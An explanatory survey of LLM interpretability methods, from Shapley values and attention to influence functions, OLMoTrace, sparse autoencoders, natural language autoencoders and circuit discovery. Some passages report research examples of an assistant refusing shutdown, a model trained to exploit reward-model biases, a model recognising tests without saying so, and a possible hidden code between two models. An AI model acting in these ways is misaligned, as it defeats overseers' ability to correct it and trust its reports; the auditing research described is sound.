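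Shapley values also take a lot of computation. The exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the prompt's words, and the number of subsets grows from four for two words to 1,048,576 for 20. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes faster estimates, such as sampling some of the subsets or fitting a weighted linear regression to them. Sampling can still take many runs of the model: adding the words of a 20-word prompt one at a time, and averaging over 1,000 random orders, would take about 20,000.

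### Is attention an explanation?

A model computes attention weights as it runs, and they show how much information it takes from each word, but a large weight doesn't necessarily mean that the word mattered to the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of importance. They could also find very different weights that led to the same prediction, which makes it hard to call any one set of weights the reason for it.

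Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with a model that gives every word equal attention. When they found alternative weights of the kind Jain and Wallace described, those weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic. They concluded that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless for explanation, which is a weaker claim than that attention explains predictions.

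DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, tried to measure faithfulness directly, using two scores. They take the words that an explanation marks as important, called the rationale. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the predicted label falls when they delete the rationale, and sufficiency is how far it falls when they delete everything else:

$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$

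$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives the predicted label $j$ for the full text $x$, and $r$ is the rationale. A faithful rationale should have a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score.

On film reviews, rationales from attention had an average comprehensiveness of 0.129, against 0.058 for randomly chosen words. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for many altered versions of the text, scored 0.187. On a fact-checking task, attention scored 0.037, barely above 0.034 for random words, while LIME scored 0.212. But on the film reviews, attention agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked as evidence, so its explanations were more plausible even though they were less faithful to the classifier.

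DeYoung and colleagues suggest that attention gave poor results because, by the time a model applies it, the numbers for each word may already contain information from other words. A high weight on the position of "good" may therefore have little to do with the word "good" itself. LLMs apply attention in many layers, so this problem is probably worse for them than for the small classifiers in these experiments.

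In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) found that attention was ineffective at increasing people's trust and reliance, even though it correlated well with importance on the tasks they studied. This counts against attention as a help to users, but it is only weak evidence about faithfulness. The measurements by DeYoung and colleagues are better evidence about that. Attention weights can suggest where to look, but they need support from an experiment that changes the input or the model.

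### When the tests disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also conflict. Suppose the classifier is 95 per cent sure that the "awful, dreadful" review is negative, 93 per cent sure with either word alone, and 50 per cent sure with neither. An explanation that marks only "awful" has a sufficiency of 0.02, which is very good, and a comprehensiveness of 0.02, which is very poor. Both scores are correct, because "awful" is enough for the prediction, but so is "dreadful" when "awful" is removed.

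Metrics for judging explanations can disagree in practice. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared four explanations of why a classifier judged the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" to be positive. Sufficiency ranked the explanation from leave-one-out best and the one from LIME worst. Another metric, the fraction of top-scoring words that one must delete before the label changes, ranked LIME best and leave-one-out worst.

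Chan and colleagues then checked how often each of six metrics scored a real explanation above random scores. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best, and the metrics based on changing the label did worst. This test could justify dropping the worst metrics, but beating random scores is a minimal requirement, and the test doesn't help when the two best metrics disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

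Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" leaves several choices open, and that these must be justified by how the explanation will be used. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the principal reasons. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons with a form of Shapley value, and found that the legal setting supported some of the procedure's choices but left others unresolved. Their account of the disagreement seems right to me, though it gives lenders room to choose whichever test makes their explanations look best.

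### From one label to a whole answer

For a classifier, each method has to explain one number, the probability of a label. An LLM's answer of 450 tokens involves 450 choices, each with its own probabilities. Scoring every word of a 20-word prompt for every token of that answer gives 9,000 scores, and these leave out the effect of earlier tokens in the answer on later ones. For instance, once ChatGPT had written "Varghese v. China Southern", "Airlines" was presumably almost certain to come next, whatever Schwartz had typed.

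Researchers can instead score the whole answer at once by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but this gives the probability of that exact wording. Deleting "please" from a prompt might lead the model to phrase the same answer differently, and "please" would then get a large score even though the answer's meaning hadn't changed. Comparing meanings avoids this, but a person or another model has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. A user with only a chat window also sees just one sampled reply and no probabilities.

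Some methods do handle generated text. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists TextGenSHAP, which applies Shapley values to answers that Google's T5 models write from retrieved documents. People reading such answers mainly want to know which document mattered, and a retrieval system's citations are supposed to show that too.

Even perfect scores for the words in the prompt might only have shown Schwartz that "bankruptcy" led ChatGPT towards certain kinds of case. They would not have shown where the name "Varghese" came from, because he had not supplied it. To find that out, he would have had to look at what the model learned in training.

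### Which documents shaped the answer?

The obvious way to measure a document's effect is to train the model again without it and compare the answers. For an LLM this would cost a fortune for each document. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. They ask how the output would change if one document had slightly more weight in training:

$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$

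Here $z$ is the document, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $f$ is the quantity to explain, such as the logarithm of the answer's probability. $L$ is the model's prediction error on the document, and its gradient gives the direction in which training on the document would push the parameters. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply error on the rest of the training data rises as the parameters move in each direction. The gradient of $f$ converts the resulting change in the parameters into a change in $f$.

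For example, suppose a model with one parameter learns the average of 100 numbers, which is 5, by minimising half the squared error, and someone adds the number 15. The gradient of the error is 5 − 15 = −10 and $H$ is 1, so the influence is 10. Dividing by 100, because the new number is one of about a hundred, gives a predicted rise in the average of 0.1, while the actual rise is 0.099.

For an LLM, the matrix $H$ is too large to invert directly, because it has a row and a column for every parameter. A model with 52 billion parameters would have an $H$ with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of $H$ from two much smaller matrices that a computer can invert. They applied it to four models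 with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied with influence functions had 300 million parameters.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions", published in August 2023, reported that the training passages with the most influence on an answer depended on the model's size. In one test answer, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the answer but had little to do with it. One, a news article about Israel's governing coalition, contained the phrase "continue existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and another influential passage described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

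An arithmetic problem about selling hair clips gave a similar result. For the smallest model, one influential passage was about a legal dispute over the clips that held up a lift. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a solution to a trigonometry problem, and the next was a calculation of an average number of friends. The largest model also transferred more between languages. In the smallest model, English passages that influenced an English answer had almost no effect on its Korean and Turkish translations, but this effect grew with model size.

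No single passage had much influence on any of the eight test answers that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model. An influence of 1 multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. No passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1, an increase of about 10 per cent. If "Varghese" arose in the same way, its sources might be thousands of real court opinions that each contributed a little. A list of them would be informative, but it would not give Schwartz a document to check.

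Grosse and colleagues did not retrain the models to check their estimates, because of the cost. Instead, they compared the estimates with the effect of a small adjustment to an already trained model, and the largest language model in that check had 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was as accurate as a much slower standard method, but this does not show that either method predicts the result of retraining. They also searched only a fraction of the training data and left out the attention parameters.

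Another limitation, more important for chatbots, is that Grosse and colleagues studied models that had only been pre-trained, while several of the test answers came from a larger assistant with further training. Their results therefore help explain how a model became able to produce a response, more than why the assistant gave that response rather than another.

Later work has addressed some of these limits. *Usable XAI* (2024) applied EK-FAC to open models with up to 13 billion parameters, so the method no longer depends on access to a company's own models. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends influence functions to models trained in more than one stage. It also tested EK-FAC on a tiny model with and without the attention parameters, which Grosse and colleagues had left out. Omitting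 them lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper describes this loss as not substantial, but it is about 15 per cent.

### Searching the training data

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to search the training data for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, searching all 4.6 trillion tokens of the training data. By comparison, Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, or roughly 5 billion tokens, for most of their results.

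OLMoTrace is fast because its developers sorted the training data in advance. They treated every position in the data as the start of a string and put all the strings in order, like entries in a dictionary. A program can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range to search, and about 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. For each position in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest string starting there that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the strings that are long or contain rare words, and shows up to ten documents for each. The process took 4.46 seconds on average for answers of about 458 tokens.

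In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace found the same words in OLMo's training data. The user could open the document and often follow a link to the original web page. The relevance of the documents was mixed. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate it, and the first document averaged 1.82 out of 3, while the top five averaged 1.50.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer or supports it. The model might have written the same words without that document, and the document might be wrong. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements, found 86 per cent of the copied tokens in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1 per cent in the decision. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, which may account for much of the difference,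 but the matches are still little help in explaining why the model decided as it did.

Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that occur in many other documents. Exact matching would also miss the scene with Hal, which shares few words with the answer it influenced.

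OLMoTrace could not have helped Schwartz, because it needs the complete training data and OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's. With that data, he could have searched for "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". If he had found nothing, he would have had good reason to doubt the case, but not proof that it was fake, since real cases can be missing from the training data.

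## Can the parts inside a model be given meanings?

An answer that comes from neither the prompt nor any one document must depend heavily on the computation in between, and describing that computation requires names for its parts. People had labelled neurons by hand, looking through the texts that activated each one. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so at ten minutes each, labelling them all would take one person about 25 years of working full time. In May 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label them instead.

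### GPT-4 describes GPT-2

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applies three steps to every neuron. First, GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "legal terms". GPT-4 then simulates the neuron by predicting its activation on each token of other passages, given only the explanation. Finally, a program scores the explanation by comparing the simulated activations with the real ones. Nick Cammarata, who now argues that most neurons are readable, had the original idea for this method.

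Suppose the explanation is "legal terms" and the passage is "the court told lawyers today".

| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 |
| court | 8 | 10 |
| told | 0 | 2 |
| lawyers | 6 | 5 |
| today | 1 | 0 |

The score is the correlation between the two columns. With $a_i$ for the real activations, $s_i$ for the simulated ones, and a bar for an average, it is

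$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}} = \frac{59}{\sqrt{56 \times 71.2}} \approx 0.93$

A perfect match scores 1, and guesses score about 0 if they are unrelated to the neuron's activity. The score depends only on the pattern of the values, so doubling every simulated value would leave it at 0.93.

OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The method also worked poorly on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. However, more capable models wrote better explanations, and scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses.

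According to OpenAI, people explained neurons better than GPT-4 did, but the gap may have been small. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes GPT-4's explanations as very close to the average quality of human ones. If so, the project would not have succeeded with a better writer. Either most neurons had no short description, or good descriptions did not score well.

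The score also doesn't measure what a neuron's activation is used for. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops could make later layers capitalize the next word, or it could be used to count sentences. It would get the same explanation and the same score in either case.

### Testing the best explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 neurons chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 (the top 0.6 per cent) whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the researchers checked whether the neuron activated on them in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron, and checked whether the explanation covered it.

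The neurons activated on 64 per cent of the examples that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50 per cent of the examples that activated the neurons. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. This test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, and an explanation might describe only the strong ones. But anyone who used these explanations to predict when a neuron would activate would often have been wrong.

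The high scores were possible because OpenAI calculated each one from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". The half about 2001 is false, but the score can reveal this only if "2001" turns up in a random passage. If 1 per cent of passages contain it, the chance that at least one of the five does is

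$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 0.049$

so about 95 times in 100 nothing tests the false half. Among the 300 explanations, a higher OpenAI score did not go with better results in the new test (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, though, which leaves little room for a correlation to appear.

In the second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the neurons did what their explanations implied. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests on numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, swapping the values of anything from 1 per cent of the neurons to all of them.

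On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, and the exception, numbers, showed only a small advantage. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones activated on the relevant words had much more effect. The paper also found that no single neuron changed the model's behaviour in any task. That is weaker evidence against the explanations, because when several neurons do the same job, changing one may do nothing even if its label is right. The comparison is stronger evidence because it shows that influential neurons could be found and that the explanations did poorly at identifying them.

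Christopher Potts, who later criticised Cammarata's essay, co-wrote the paper. He and his colleagues also doubted that English was precise enough for explaining neurons. One explanation reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. More than 30 per cent of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". Potts and his colleagues were more hopeful about formal languages, such as programming languages, and about studying groups of neurons together.

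### Looking for directions instead of neurons

If superposition caused such results, researchers first had to find the overlapping directions. In autumn 2023, two groups did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations by combining a few features from a long list.

The version that Cunningham and colleagues used has an encoder, which works out how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

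$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b)$

$\hat{x} = M^{\top} c$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one token, and each row of the matrix $M$ is the direction of one feature. Multiplying $M$ by $x$ measures how far the activations extend in each direction. The numbers in $b$ raise or lower these readings, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. What remains is $c$, the list of feature strengths, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible:

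$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i c_i$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features, weighted by $\alpha$. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of every direction because the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by using longer directions and smaller strengths.

The wheel of five features stored in two neurons shows the penalty's effect. When only "dog" is present, the activations are 1 and 0, and "apple" and "tax" also each get a reading of 0.31. If $b$ is zero, all three features stay active. If $b$ is −0.31 for every feature, only "dog" stays active, with a strength of 0.69. The last column uses $\alpha = 0.1$.

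| Setting | Active features | Reconstruction error | Sum of strengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | Dog, apple, tax | 0.036 | 1.62 | 0.198 |
| Threshold of 0.31 | Dog | 0.095 | 0.69 | 0.165 |

The first setting gives the better reconstruction, but it includes an apple and a tax that aren't there. Adding the penalty reverses the ranking, but it also lowers the dog's measured strength to 0.69 from its true value of 1. This example takes the directions as known, whereas a real autoencoder has to find them without being told which features to look for.

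Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Each layer of Pythia-70M outputs 512 numbers per token, so an autoencoder with twice as many features has 1,024. The researchers had GPT-4 describe the features and scored the descriptions by OpenAI's method. On average, descriptions of features scored higher than descriptions of individual numbers, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

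These are the results for the first five features in one layer, in the arbitrary order of the autoencoder's own list:

| GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", with weaker activity for names and some nouns | 0.57 |
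| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

They average about 0.31, so "more interpretable" meant better than some poor alternatives. Interpretability was also measured with the same kind of score that Huang and colleagues found unreliable that month.

The causal evidence was stronger. One feature activated almost only on apostrophes, though not on all of them. Removing it from the model's activations mainly lowered the score of the token "s", as one would expect if the model uses it to write "let's". Other features handled the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't", so "apostrophes" would have been too broad a label. In another experiment, the researchers changed the name in a sentence about Alice giving somebody a snack and copied feature strengths from one version to the other. They could shift the model's predictions with fewer changes than when they used directions from a standard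 statistical method.

In October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published similar work on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that one of the model's neurons was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to Anthropic's summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the autoencoder split the layer's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which were which found the features much easier to interpret. Using a human rater avoids the problems of GPT-4's scoring, but it measures whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. The one-layer model was also much simpler than the models behind ChatGPT.

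### What became of sparse autoencoders

Anthropic tried the method on a commercial model in May 2024. It trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, as summarised in Feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026). Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. Others related to deception, sycophancy or bias. Strengthening or weakening a feature could change what Claude wrote. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude claimed to be the bridge. OpenAI published a similar study of GPT-4 the following month.

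So the method worked on large models, at least in the sense that it produced features people could recognise. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested whether the features helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. In March 2025, the team reported that the features did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler tool that computes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probe also did well on prompts unlike those it had learned from. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

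This result is strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect something already known, but weaker evidence against using them for discovery, because a probe needs labelled examples and so someone must already have decided what to look for. Potts's objections apply to both uses. A label such as "legal terms and court case references" is as vague for a feature as for a neuron. Potts also helped write AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at steering a model.

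Researchers still use the method. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey from October, cites work that uses it to strengthen refusals, remove knowledge from a model and select training data. It also cites a theoretical study of the method's limits and a paper arguing that some features are not single directions, which would contradict an assumption behind the basic autoencoder. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the model's weights to try to answer the question in its title. Researchers were still asking that question more than two years after the first experiments, which suggests that labelling features by the texts that activate them had settled little.

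### Turning activations into paragraphs

A sparse autoencoder gives a researcher a list of active features, and someone still has to interpret each one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that also compresses and rebuilds activations, but uses ordinary text as the compressed form.

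It takes two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second, the reconstructor, receives only these paragraphs and tries to produce the original activations. If it succeeds, the text must have contained much of the information. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to a smaller reconstruction error, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of the text. With $h$ for the original activations, $\hat{h}$ for the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ for the average activations over many texts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

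$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the fraction is 0.7. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to make sense to a person. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both models first on summaries of texts written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

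They also tested whether an explanation described something the model used. Claude Opus 4.6 follows the line about a carrot and "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit", and the explanation of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited that explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "carrot" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house". They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then usually stopped writing "rabbit" and ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

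The most useful result concerned a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Explanations of its activations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the answer began. In one case, "Russian" appeared before the prompt had mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with untranslated answers. Anyone with access to the data could check these documents.

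A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model. For example, it had learned to add chocolate to recipes because the reward model supposedly favored recipes with chocolate. AI agents had to find the cause of this behavior. Those with a natural language autoencoder could do so even without access to the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had the relevant knowledge in its parameters. Only auditors with access to a model's parameters, such as its developers, would have this advantage.

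The method's explanations can also include things that Claude leaves out of its answers. On 10 of 16 standard tests, more than 5 per cent of Opus 4.6's responses had at least one explanation suggesting that the model recognised a test. On seven of those ten tests, no response mentioned recognising a test. The same detector was triggered by 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. These percentages can be used to compare tests, but they do not measure how sure Claude was.

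The verbalizer can make things up. In the rhyme example, it referred to earlier text that did not exist, and false claims about the text remained common throughout training. Claims about a general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim that recurred over several tokens was more likely to be true. A reader can check claims about the text against the prompt, but cannot check a claim that Claude suspects a test this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could infer things the activations do not contain. They recommend using its explanations to form hypotheses and then testing those by other means, which seems right given that it gets details wrong.

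The method also takes a lot of computation. Improving a system for Google's Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about five million tokens, which is roughly where the researchers consider the method impractical.

### Words that a model is ready to use

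In July 2026, another Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee and colleagues, introduced a method that needs less compute. It converts activations into a ranked list of single words, which leaves less room for invention than full sentences do. The ranking depends on which words the activations tend to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text.

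To find this out, the researchers calculate how a slight change in one layer's activations would change the final layer's, both for the current token and for later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. For a new prompt, they multiply the activations by this average and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary:

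$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$

"Norm" rescales the numbers, the matrix $W_U$ turns them into scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues call the whole procedure the Jacobian lens.

Averaging a direction's effects across prompts separates its general tendency from effects that depend on context. Suppose a change in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of two prompts, but raises "blue" by 3 in one and lowers it by 3 in the other. On average, the direction promotes "spider" and has no effect on "blue". A linear probe, by contrast, can detect information in the activations that the model never uses.

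When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", without changing the other activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, swapping that step produced the corresponding new answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

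These experiments come much closer than GPT-4's neuron labels to the standard that Huang and colleagues set, because the label predicts what happens when somebody changes the part it describes. In another test, on 90 questions, the researchers found the direction for each middle step without using the lens, then split it into the portion that lens words could express and the remainder. Swapping the first portion changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials, although it typically held only 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when the researchers also held the lens words fixed.

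But a word on the list does not always affect the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it processed their question. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was on the list in both cases, so reading the list alone would not have shown which task depended on the word. The researchers think that models use these representations when they must report something or reason flexibly with it, and do more routine processing elsewhere. They say they can't yet predict which tasks will use the representations.

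Gurnee and colleagues compare this arrangement to the global workspace, a theory of how the human brain makes some information available for speech and deliberate reasoning. The comparison does not settle whether Claude has experiences, and they take no position on that. Anthropic published a commentary on the paper by invited outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of the theory that inspired much of the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, reproduces a small example on an open model. This is a useful check on the method, but the main percentages still come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

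The lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers cannot make sense of some later readings. It typically finds about 25 active words at a time, which account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Each word must also be a single token, so "prompt injection", the term for hidden instructions in a text, appears as two separate entries. The lens also doesn't show how the words are related. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that all three are present, but not how the model got from one to the next.

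## Can a mechanism found inside a model be used to correct its errors?

To trace the steps between the words on a list of active words, researchers have to find out which parts of a model affect which others. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one activation in a running model with the value it had on a different prompt. If the answer changes, that part of the model affects the answer and may be a place to make a repair.

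### Mary, John and the store

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, gets this right. Each of the model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, and each head has its own weights for how much information to take from each earlier token.

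The researchers ran the model on the sentence and recorded the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John". They then ran it on a version with three unrelated names, which has the same grammar but no right answer, and saved the output of every head. Finally, they ran the first sentence again with one head's output copied from the second run:

$\text{effect of a head} = \text{gap in the original run} - \text{gap with that head's output copied}$

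A positive effect means the head made "Mary" more likely relative to "John". Over many such sentences the gap averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. Wang and colleagues also restricted the copying to the path between one head and another, so they could start at the output and work backwards.

Three heads near the end of the model, called name movers, take information mainly from "Mary" and copy it to the output. Four earlier heads stop the name movers from doing the same with "John". Those four depend on heads that detect, at the second "John", that the name has already appeared. The model therefore discards the repeated name and outputs the other. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

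Switching off all three name movers reduced the gap by only 5 per cent, because other heads compensated. To check whether they had missed anything else, the researchers tested the whole circuit in two ways. First, they replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages, and 87 per cent of the gap remained. Then they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should have the same effect on each if the circuit is complete. For some sets of heads, the results differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original gap, so the circuit was still missing parts of the mechanism.

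The researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the correct name, "Mary", should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the model preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers concede that somebody could have found these examples without the circuit, and predicting the error did not give them a way to remove it.

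Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because researchers can compare new methods with earlier work on the circuit. That is useful for testing methods, but GPT-2 small is tiny by 2026 standards.

### Faster searches and a bigger model

Finding the circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and considers each incoming connection in turn, replacing what passes along it with activations from a corrupted prompt. ACDC permanently removes the connection if

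$D(G \| H_{\text{new}}) - D(G \| H) < \tau$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the circuit so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the circuit without that connection. $D$ measures how far a circuit's probabilities differ from the model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

ACDC, an algorithm that finds which of a model's connections matter for a task, was tested on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and ACDC also recovered all five types of component in their circuit.

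On the Mary and John task, however, ACDC missed the heads that lower the score of "Mary" unless the threshold was very small. Results also varied with the corrupted prompts and the measure of success. When two connections do the same job, ACDC can delete one, which hides that the model had a backup. Conmy and colleagues also note that the human-made circuits they used as the correct answers may contain mistakes.

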